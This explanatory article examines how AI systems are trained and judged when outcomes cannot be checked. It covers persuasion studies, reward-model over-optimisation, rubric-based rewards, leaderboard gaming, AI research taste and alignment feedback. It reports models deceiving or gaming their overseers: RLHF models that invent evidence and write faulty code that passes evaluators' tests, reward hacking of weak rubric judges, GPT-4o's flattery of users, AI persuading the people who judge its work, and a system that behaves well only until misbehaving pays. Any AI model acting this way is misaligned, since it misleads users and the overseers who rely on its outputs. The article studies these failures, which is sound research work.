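The best field evidence favours humans. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied phone calls to borrowers who had missed a payment and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. Having humans take over after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. A draft from February 2024 reported the AI's disadvantage, so the AI callers are far older than the models that beat the debaters. A modern AI might do much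 better, but testing that would require a new trial.

### Towards the truth or away from it

A persuasion score measures how much people's views changed, not whether they became more accurate. Many of the policy questions have no correct answer, so the experiments couldn't measure whether people moved closer to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues could check the persuaders' facts, and found that some models were more accurate on average than the humans and others were much less accurate. They also cite studies in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to give them up.

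Even when the AI is right, people may not become better at finding the truth. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether information was true. The chatbot reliably corrected their mistakes during the conversations, but their accuracy on new items they judged alone got worse over that period.

### Verified and unverified claims

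| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI changes strangers' political views more than expert humans do in a short text chat | Verified, including against champion debaters |
| AI raises more money than professional canvassers in a text chat | Verified for a £1 bonus and one charity |
| AI argues better than experts at the same length and speed | Not supported, since it tied with the coached debaters |
| AI's advantage lasts for months | Weakly supported, and the remaining lead is small |
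| AI beats experts in person, or persuaders whom people already trust | Untested in these trials |
| AI changes more votes than a human campaign could | Unverified |

Most of the unverified claims could be tested. A charity could assign real donors at random to AI or human fundraisers and compare how much each group had given a year later. Persuasion is therefore much easier to check than strategic advice, as long as the claim is that AI changes what people think or do, not that it makes their beliefs more accurate.

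### Persuading the judge

An AI might persuade the person who judges its work. If it can make a weak research proposal sound strong, its ratings can rise even though its proposals haven't improved. This problem affects every check that relies on the judgement of someone who reads the AI's own case for its work.

Participants' ratings in the persuasion experiments may not accurately describe what the AI did. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, participants' ratings of its arguments' strength fell by about 12 points, and so did their ratings of how much they had learned. Those lower ratings may be accurate, since the slowed-down AI did supply fewer facts. The ratings in the donation experiment are harder to explain. The AI was told to use only one of seven persuasion techniques, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven. It may have used the others anyway, or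 people who liked the conversation may have rated everything about it more highly.

Expert judges should be harder to sway than the public. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew little. The difference is modest, but none of the participants was an expert assessing work in their own field.

AI judges can be misled too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), plausible explanations changed their verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did, even though the answers being judged stayed the same.

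*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against the story, or ten minutes to check a program. Across two question-answering set-ups and one programming set-up, RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The question-answering model had learned to invent evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

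ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious faults in this experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never saw the stories. When the critics fixed these problems in one set-up and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They didn't retest the other two set-ups or repeat the human evaluations.

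So the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It is better evidence that a model can learn to win approval when neither it nor the scorer has the information needed to tell whether an answer is correct. The scorer could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. Someone judging a ten-year plan is in a partly similar position, because the plan's results aren't known yet.

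None of these studies tested whether an AI that out-persuades experts can also get expert judges to overrate its research or strategic advice. Evaluators could test this by giving experts proposals with planted flaws and letting the AI defend half of the proposals. If the experts missed more flaws in the defended ones, the difference would show how much the AI's persuasive skill had distorted their judgement. But the test would cover only flaws that people already know how to plant.

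Evaluators could also limit how much the AI writes in its own defence. The slowed-down AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater, though it still moved people by nearly ten points. A limit would make judges harder to mislead, but they would also see less of the evidence when the AI was right.

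## What do developers use when there is no outcome to train or test on?

For many tasks, developers train AI systems to win judges' approval because they have no other signal. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, and a model learns whatever raises that score, even if its developers wanted something else. Training for approval therefore risks teaching the system to mislead its judges.

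Developers can score code by running tests. Where no such test exists, they can train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, or have an AI model grade answers against a rubric. They can also train only on tasks that have right answers and hope the skill carries over.

### Predicting what people prefer

Developers usually have people choose between two answers at a time, then train a reward model to predict those choices. They use its predictions to score the main model's answers during training. People judge once, and the reward model can then score as many answers as training needs. Tong and colleagues' citation predictor worked the same way, with citations in place of people's choices.

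Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Where and What to Reward?* by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only learned to continue text, on 5,000 chat prompts without reference answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's replies with another model's, rose from 4.3% to 61.2%. Training the same base model instead on 5,000 maths problems with an automatic answer checker raised its win rate to only 29.9%.

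The win rates depend heavily on the judge, although the chat-trained model ranked higher with both judges. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the chat-trained model won 21.9% of comparisons and the maths-trained model won 8.9%.

A reward model is also limited by the judgment of the people whose choices it learned from. If they couldn't tell an excellent research plan from a fairly good one, their choices would contain little information about the difference, and the reward model would be unlikely to learn it.

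### How a proxy stops working

Training against a reward model usually improves answers at first, but too much of it can make them worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy score lowers the true score.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured what happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large "gold standard" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. When they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

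Gao and colleagues found formulas that fit the gold score. The simpler one applies when a model writes many answers and developers keep the one that the reward model scores highest:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d × (α − β × log d). Suppose, as an invented example of the simpler case, that α is 1, β is 0.25 and the proxy score equals d:

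| Answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

Picking the best of 22,000 answers gives no better results than picking the best of six, although the proxy score is three times as high.

Luck explains part of the gap. If a proxy score is the true quality plus a random error, the answer with the highest score is probably both good and lucky. If quality and error vary by the same amount, only half of that answer's lead reflects better quality. But Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved random errors would only slow the improvement, never make the true score fall. The true score probably falls because the search finds unusual answers that the reward model scores far too high.

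Larger reward models and more comparisons raise the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did barely better than guessing. One weakness of their experiment is that an AI model stood in for human opinion. Still, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a reward model. That study treated GPT-4's choices as the truth.

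Gao and colleagues could see when to stop because they had the gold score. A developer training a model to choose research problems would have only the proxy score, which keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

### Two proxies that misled developers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

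The update's results on OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results and launched the update. The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The testers had noticed something the measurements missed, which is a point in favour of expert judgement. But testers may have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI does not report how often that happens. It has since committed to blocking launches based on such doubts, even when the measurements look good.

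In the other case, earlier the same month, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a score of 1417 on the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard. A version tuned for conversation had earned that score, and it ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, and fell to fifth when the leaderboard adjusted for style. The version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd.

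The Decoder cautions that the gaps between models were often marginal and that some older systems ranked above better-regarded ones, so 32nd place doesn't prove that Maverick was poor. Maverick's results on questions about long stories are stronger evidence against treating the Arena score as a measure of general ability. It answered 28.1% correctly at a length where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference, and that they had changed their rules.

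A company can also raise its score by entering many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points above the true value, and the company would seem to have made progress.

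Training on a leaderboard's own data helps too. Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9% by increasing the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70%. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and the result is easy to understand without trusting them, because a model trained on one kind of question gets better at it.

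### Marking answers against a rubric

A rubric breaks the question of how good an answer is into several narrower ones. For a question about a sudden headache, a rubric might give five points for advising urgent care, three for asking about other symptoms and two for mentioning medicines. An AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets. An answer that meets the first and last gets seven points out of ten, and the model receives a reward of 0.7.

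Rubrics can work better than a single overall mark. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two as rewards for medical and science questions. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. HealthBench is also marked with rubrics, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond may better show whether the model learned more than how to satisfy rubrics. The method is also cheap, with *Autorubric* (2026) reporting a small training run in which the AI judge cost about $12.

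Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this kind of training goes wrong. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three leading models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but the panel's marks were not used in training.

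With the weak judge, the training marks rose sharply, but the panel's marks rose much less and then levelled off. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. In medicine, the whole panel rejected 39% of these near the start of training and 65% at the end. The judge often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that were on the right topic but never made the required point. With the strong judge, the share the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

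The rubrics still had problems when the judge was better. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. When it compared the answers without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and about 9% rewarded avoiding something, such as a false claim. The people or models who write rubrics can list facts an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it might be wrong.

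The panel's verdict without rubrics is still an AI opinion. But AI judges, including judges of prose, often favour longer answers. This panel preferred the more concise ones, so that bias is unlikely to explain the result.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the model write answers with a rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without one. In the weak-judge runs, this measure stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's marks, while the training judge's marks were still rising. It would have helped a developer stop near the peak. But in the strong-judge runs it kept improving to the end, even as the panel judged the answers worse overall, so developers can't use it to detect that a rubric has left something out.

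The panel was much more capable than the model being trained. A company training its own best model may have no stronger AI to check it with.

### Training on tasks that have right answers

Developers can avoid judges by training on tasks that software can mark, such as maths problems and bug fixes. They then have to hope that the model also gets better at work that software can't mark.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that developers can train AI to do research without a perfect score for finished work. It predicts that a reward model trained on opinions of research quality would produce "slop", meaning work that looks good but isn't useful. Developers could instead use easier tasks to build habits that help with any research, such as checking work, considering other approaches and questioning assumptions. Universities train human researchers without waiting for each student to get feedback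 on hundreds of papers, though they don't reliably produce good researchers.

Yin and colleagues' results partly support this. Training on maths alone raised the small model's win rate on everyday requests from 4.3% to 29.9%, although some of that gain may have come from learning to answer questions at all. The benefit then seems to level off, and more checkable questions did not make up for the lack of open-ended ones. A similar model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects and all with known answers, had a win rate of 30.3%.

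Skill carried over much better in the opposite direction, from chat to maths. The model trained only on chat prompts, with no reference answers, scored 79.2% on a set of maths problems, compared with 79.8% for the model trained on maths and 71.6% before any training. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may partly recognise correct reasoning. They used small models that answered in a single turn without extended thinking, so larger models may behave differently. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) also reports that maths and code-editing scores stayed stable or improved slightly after training on open-ended application building.

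Skills learned on one kind of task transfer unevenly to others, even when both have right answers. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding, whereas in Yin and colleagues' experiment maths training raised one coding score from 58.5% to 82.9%. Within coding, the evidence from recent models is more consistent. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that after Kimi K2.7 Code was trained on 1,700 expert-built tasks, the model's scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points on six outside benchmarks. It also completed five of 20 software projects that take several hours, up from one. This shows that practice on some coding tasks helps with others, but it doesn't show that such practice helps with choosing a research problem.

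Evidence on how well leading models do open-ended work is mixed. Newer models did better in Anthropic's test of suggested next steps, but only one of the models in *TASTE* clearly beat chance at matching researchers' preferences.

Even clear improvement at open-ended tasks wouldn't show that skill carries over from other training, because companies rarely reveal everything they trained a model on. A model may have become better at suggesting experiments because it practised maths, or because its developers rewarded good suggestions directly. Researchers could test which explanation is right by training copies of one model with and without open-ended tasks, as Yin and colleagues did. But they would still need a way to score the open-ended work, and Yin and colleagues had to use AI judges for that.

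### When poor attempts make a task look uncheckable

Models can improve steadily at a task for years without producing anything useful. In 2026 a researcher tested this by asking 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in which a small neural network identifies a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and each plans its moves by simulating how the game might continue.

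The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts. Before GPT-5, almost every attempt failed as a whole, but the number of requirements the models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1 and o3 produced code that looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the contest between the players into cooperation. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts substantially reproduced the experiment.

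Simple arithmetic shows why success can seem to arrive suddenly. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 98% | 75% |

Someone who looked only at whether the whole experiment worked would see almost nothing until the model was already good at every part.

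The researcher also argues that the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023, because the attempts were so far from correct that checking them would have shown little difference between them. Once the models produced partial solutions, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. By this argument, a task that looks unverifiable today may look that way only because current attempts are poor.

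That is a good reason not to treat a model's present failures at research as permanent. But the evidence is one task with three attempts per model, and the researcher could write the requirements because the paper had already described a working experiment. Nobody has an equivalent description of the best research direction for the next ten years. Experts could list features that good proposals usually have, but a model could learn to include them all in a proposal not worth carrying out.

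## How much does AI progress depend on these abilities?

If developers can't reliably train or test an AI on choosing research projects, how much that slows AI development depends on how often the work requires such choices. AI development depends directly on research taste and on compute allocation, the decision about which experiments get a company's chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments that someone had to choose.

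AI progress depends partly on forecasting and strategy. A company relies on forecasts when it orders chips years ahead or guesses whether a method that works in a small model will work in a large one. It needs strategy to decide whether to focus on coding tools or chatbots. It can check its guess about the larger model within months, but it may never get clear evidence of whether it chose the right product.

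AI progress hardly depends on prose or persuasion. Customers may prefer a chatbot that writes well, and persuasive executives can raise money from the outside investors who pay for much of the laboratories' spending. But an AI doesn't need to write a great novel to help train its successor. The main question is therefore how much progress depends on taste.

### Progress in small steps

Anthropic argues that AI development can speed up greatly even if AI never acquires good research taste. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude already does this well. Anthropic concludes that large-scale progress depends mostly on how fast researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how quickly they get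 results.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 supports this. Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

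The agents had about ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were more efficient. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models in Anthropic's products. The agents were very good at raising the score, but the score was an imperfect measure of usefulness.

Small steps in AI research also require choosing what to work on. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with Claude, now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. When ideas and code become easy to produce, choosing between them takes up more of the remaining effort.

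Small experiments can't always show which method to choose. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Some improvements therefore seem to show their full value only in very large training runs, where a company needs good judgement most.

### Finding the right question

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that in most fields the hard part of important research is finding the right question or angle, not writing the code or running the experiments, and that revolutionary ideas and ordinary good research require the same skill in different degrees. If so, Anthropic can't set the rare breakthroughs aside, because the small steps also depend on that skill.

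The post doesn't measure any of this. It also acknowledges that new ideas often come from running experiments. This supports Anthropic's case, because an AI that ran many more experiments would give people more chances to have ideas.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, offer some direct evidence. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed what the agents wrote. The agents couldn't look up the answers, which were unpublished, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

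One question was whether researchers could break a chatbot's personality into separate traits and adjust them by changing the model's weights (its internal numbers). The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and chips for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

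The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' starting ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents went wrong afterwards. The one working on the alarm tried and ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

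Both agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which spotted many of the faults the authors later found. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and found much the same failings. But the study used only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered them their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, a view they disclose. The team couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

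The study is good evidence that an AI can do the engineering of a research project without having the judgement to finish it well. It is weaker evidence about AI progress as a whole, because Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising well-defined scores.

### The slow tenth

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 10 of them setting the direction, and AI does the other 90 days of work 20 times faster, in 4.5 days. The project now takes 14.5 days, so it runs about 7 times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time at all, the project would still take 10 days, so it could never run more than 10 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

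overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (d + (1 − d) ÷ s)

Here d is the share of the work that stays at its old speed and s is how many times faster the rest becomes.

| Share of work spent on direction-setting | Overall speed-up if the rest runs 20 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 17 times | 100 times |
| 5% | about 10 times | 20 times |
| 10% | about 7 times | 10 times |
| 25% | about 3.5 times | 4 times |

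Anthropic thinks direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work, so on its estimate the work could go more than 7 times faster without any improvement in AI's taste. But in the 100-day example, direction-setting would grow from 10% of the project's time to 69%, so any further speed-up would have to come mostly from faster direction-setting.

The example assumes that people set directions no faster than before, that each project needs as much direction as it used to, and that the company has enough chips to run the experiments 20 times faster. It also assumes that nobody needs to check the AI's work, but Anthropic reports that reviewing code has already become a bottleneck, so people may have to do more than set directions. Researchers could save some time by planning the next project while the AI works on the current one, but with 10 days of planning per project, they still couldn't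 speed up more than tenfold.

The company could escape the limit by letting the AI set directions too. Suppose the whole project then ran 20 times faster, but the AI chose worse projects than people did. The company would still come out ahead if the AI's projects were worth, on average, more than about a third as much as people's (6.9 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.34). Checking whether they were would be hard, because the company would have to measure how good the AI's choices are.

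If chips are scarce, choosing the wrong experiments slows progress more. A company that has enough chips for only 50 experiments gains little from an AI that plans them faster, and if each experiment is a third as useful, the company makes a third of the progress.

### Taste in forecasts of AI progress

People who build mathematical models of AI progress have to decide how much taste matters. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), taste drives most of what happens after AI has taken over coding. AI first automates a company's programming, then its taste improves to match that of the best human researcher, and after that it improves itself without people. The model calculates research effort as taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. In the December 2025 edition, a typical researcher has a taste of 1 and someone in the top 0.1% has 3.7, so replacing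 the typical researcher with the top one has the same effect as running experiments 3.7 times as fast.

Taste alone could make progress faster and faster, even with no more chips. Whether it does depends on two numbers:

rate of software progress ∝ (software efficiency)^(m − β)

Software efficiency measures how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing. The number m is how many times the AI's taste doubles each time efficiency doubles, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find. If β is 1 and m is 0.8, progress slows by about 13% with each doubling of efficiency. If m is 1.2 instead, progress speeds up by about 15%, and the gains compound until the software nears its limits.

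Taste alone produces this kind of acceleration in about 38% of simulations that use the settings Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose in 2025. Those settings give a 26% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost all mental work, arrives within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised his own estimates to 30% and 60% to account for factors outside the simulation, such as AI speeding up chip production.

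The time between the two milestones depends heavily on how quickly taste improves, and there is little evidence about that rate. The AI Futures Project says data supports only some of its settings and the rest are intuitive guesses. TasteVal's compute multiplier could replace some of these guesses, but only for experimental taste. The calculation also averages taste across a company's researchers, although one research director can steer everyone else's work.

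Other forecasts, such as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), don't separate taste from software engineering. METR's forecast aims only to predict when AI will automate AI R&D, not how quickly AI would improve afterwards. The AI Futures Project can model that later improvement because it treats taste as a separate stage. METR also points out that changing one assumption about coding ability can move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049, so taste isn't the only uncertain assumption that matters.

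Cunningham and colleagues don't quantify taste either. They mention a lack of it as one reason research might still run short of human labour, and list modelling it as future work. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

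Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 9% compounded over 16 points gives roughly the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported. Both they and Anthropic think the staff's figure is probably too high, so the true gain may be lower still. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

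Amdahl's law suggests that relying on human taste might let such an acceleration start but would end it quickly. Suppose AI has already made research four times as productive, but people still do the direction-setting, a tenth of the work, at the old speed. Productivity can then rise to at most ten times its original level, and at 15% a point it would get there after about 6.5 points.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit, which arises because AI is better at some kinds of technical improvement than others. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run on fewer chips, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing, and AI makes one ten times as efficient but can't improve the other, the total falls only to 55% of what it was. Even if the first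 process needed no computing at all, the total would only halve. But they add that a narrow system might happen to find a method that helps everywhere.

### Judging the total

A laboratory can eventually judge its decisions by their combined result, so it doesn't have to score each one separately. It can test the finished model on benchmarks, compare it with rivals' models and see whether customers pay for it. This check works even when nobody could have said in advance which choices were good. Alignment research may largely lack this kind of evidence.

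Cunningham and colleagues describe one measure, the growth in algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing a company needs to reach the same capability) divided by the growth in research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, which gives a ratio of 1. If a company let an AI direct its research and the ratio rose well above 1, that would be some evidence that the AI was choosing well, even if nobody understood its reasons.

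Outsiders would struggle to use this check. Published estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole training process run from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, and there is little public information about how much computing has gone into leading models since 2024. A company knows its own figures, but each of the signals available to it has a different weakness:

| Signal | Rough delay after the decision | What else affects it |
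|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | Hours to weeks | Whether the result holds in a much larger model |
| Benchmark scores of the finished model | Months | Training data, chips and tuning for the benchmark |
| Revenue | Months to years | Price, marketing and what rivals release |
| Other laboratories adopting the method | Often years | Whether the company published it, and fashion |

### Two research directors

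Suppose two laboratories start with the same model, chips and staff. An AI directs research at one and an experienced scientist directs it at the other. Each director picks 20 projects a year, and every success raises the laboratory's model one point on a trustworthy measure of ability. The AI's projects succeed 40% of the time and the scientist's 30%.

After a year, the AI's laboratory should have gained eight points and the scientist's six. But luck affects both totals, so there is only about a 69% chance the AI's laboratory is ahead, and a 20% chance it is behind. After five years, the chance it is ahead rises to about 92%. An evaluator would need about 350 projects from each director to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take nearly 18 years.

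A bigger difference would show up much sooner. If the AI's projects succeeded 60% of the time, about 40 projects from each director, or two years' work, would be enough. So aggregate results could show within a few years that an AI was a far better research director than a good human, but not that it was slightly better.

Real laboratories would be harder to compare because they have different staff and chips, and they copy each other's methods. If the scientist's laboratory adopted the AI's best ideas as soon as they became known, the gap would stay small and the AI would look ordinary. If one laboratory's director chose projects to raise its model's rank on a public leaderboard, the benchmark scores would overstate how good the model was, as they did for Meta's Llama 4.

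### Which decision deserves the credit?

Even a clear lead would not show which of the AI's decisions produced it. The obvious test is to train the model again without one of the changes and see how much worse it gets, but the effects of changes often depend on each other. Suppose the AI's laboratory made two changes, with these results:

| Changes made | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| New architecture only | 0 |
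| New training data only | 1 |
| Both | 4 |

Removing the architecture change from the finished model lowers its score by three points, and removing the data change lowers it by four. The losses total seven points, although the two changes together raised the score by only four. If the laboratory had tried the architecture first, it would have seen no benefit and might have dropped the change. If it had tried the data first, the architecture would have looked like the more valuable change.

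Twenty changes can be combined in more than a million ways, and no company could train a large model for each combination. A company can test combinations in small models, but the results may not hold at full size.

The aggregate gives a company only one score for a year's work, which is far too little to train an AI on. But the company can still use it to decide whether to keep or replace its research director, without knowing which decisions were right. Shareholders judge chief executives the same way, with the same risk of rewarding luck.

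For small projects, a large company could compare the two directors more cleanly by having them work at the same time with randomly assigned engineers. The Anthropic Fellows Program could do something similar with research proposals. If each director ran 175 projects a year, two years would be enough to detect the difference between a 40% and a 30% success rate.

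## Does alignment research lose more when outcomes cannot be checked?

A laboratory that doubts its AI research director can train the model the director recommends and see how good it is. The equivalent test of an alignment method would be to give a very capable AI system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so the laboratory would learn of a failure only after the harm had occurred.

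### Direct tests and safe tests

Griffin (2026), who works on alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that capabilities researchers can get feedback that is both fairly direct and fairly safe, and that alignment researchers may not be able to. Griffin describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving an untested drug to patients is the most direct way to find out whether it works, but a poisonous drug would kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish harms nobody, but the cells may react differently from a person.

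The argument covers even fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Griffin's example is writing a good document about a company's culture. Nobody can define a perfect one, but the document might eventually affect profit, which the company can measure. Similarly, people struggle to say whether a research idea is good, but a good idea eventually improves a model's benchmark scores. This feedback may be rare, but collecting it isn't dangerous.

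Profit would be a poor test of one document, because luck and everything else the company does affect profit far more. Outcomes are a better test of a year's research, because a laboratory can judge the combined result. For alignment, Griffin thinks even the combined result may be impossible to check, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the system. A company could instead train an AI to produce alignment research that impresses human reviewers, but the AI might learn only how to impress them.

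Griffin claims only that the feedback itself does no harm. Automating capabilities research could still be unsafe, because it could produce a misaligned system.

### Four questions about an outcome

Some alignment research deals with faults that people can already observe, such as flattery. The table separates this work from the very different task of establishing that a superintelligence would be safe.

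| Question | Capabilities research | Fixing an observed fault | Showing that a superintelligence is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an outcome eventually arrive? | Usually, in benchmark scores and sales | Usually, when people test or use the model | Perhaps only if the system turns out to be unsafe |
| Is it safe to wait for? | Usually, though it costs time and money | Usually | No |
| Can researchers try again? | Yes, while they have money and chips | Yes | Possibly not |
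| Does an error show? | A bad model shows, but a good idea that nobody tried doesn't | Often, unless the model has only learned to pass the tests | Possibly not until it is too late |

Success is better evidence of ability than good behavior is of good intentions. A system that makes a program run 50 times faster has shown that it can do so, but one that behaves well for ten years may be aligned, or may not yet have had a good enough opportunity to gain from behaving badly.

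The chance to try again may matter most. Carlsmith points out that a company can start a new training run if reward hacking or flattery ruins one. If the same fault gets into a safety case (the argument and evidence that a system is safe to release), the company might not get a second attempt.

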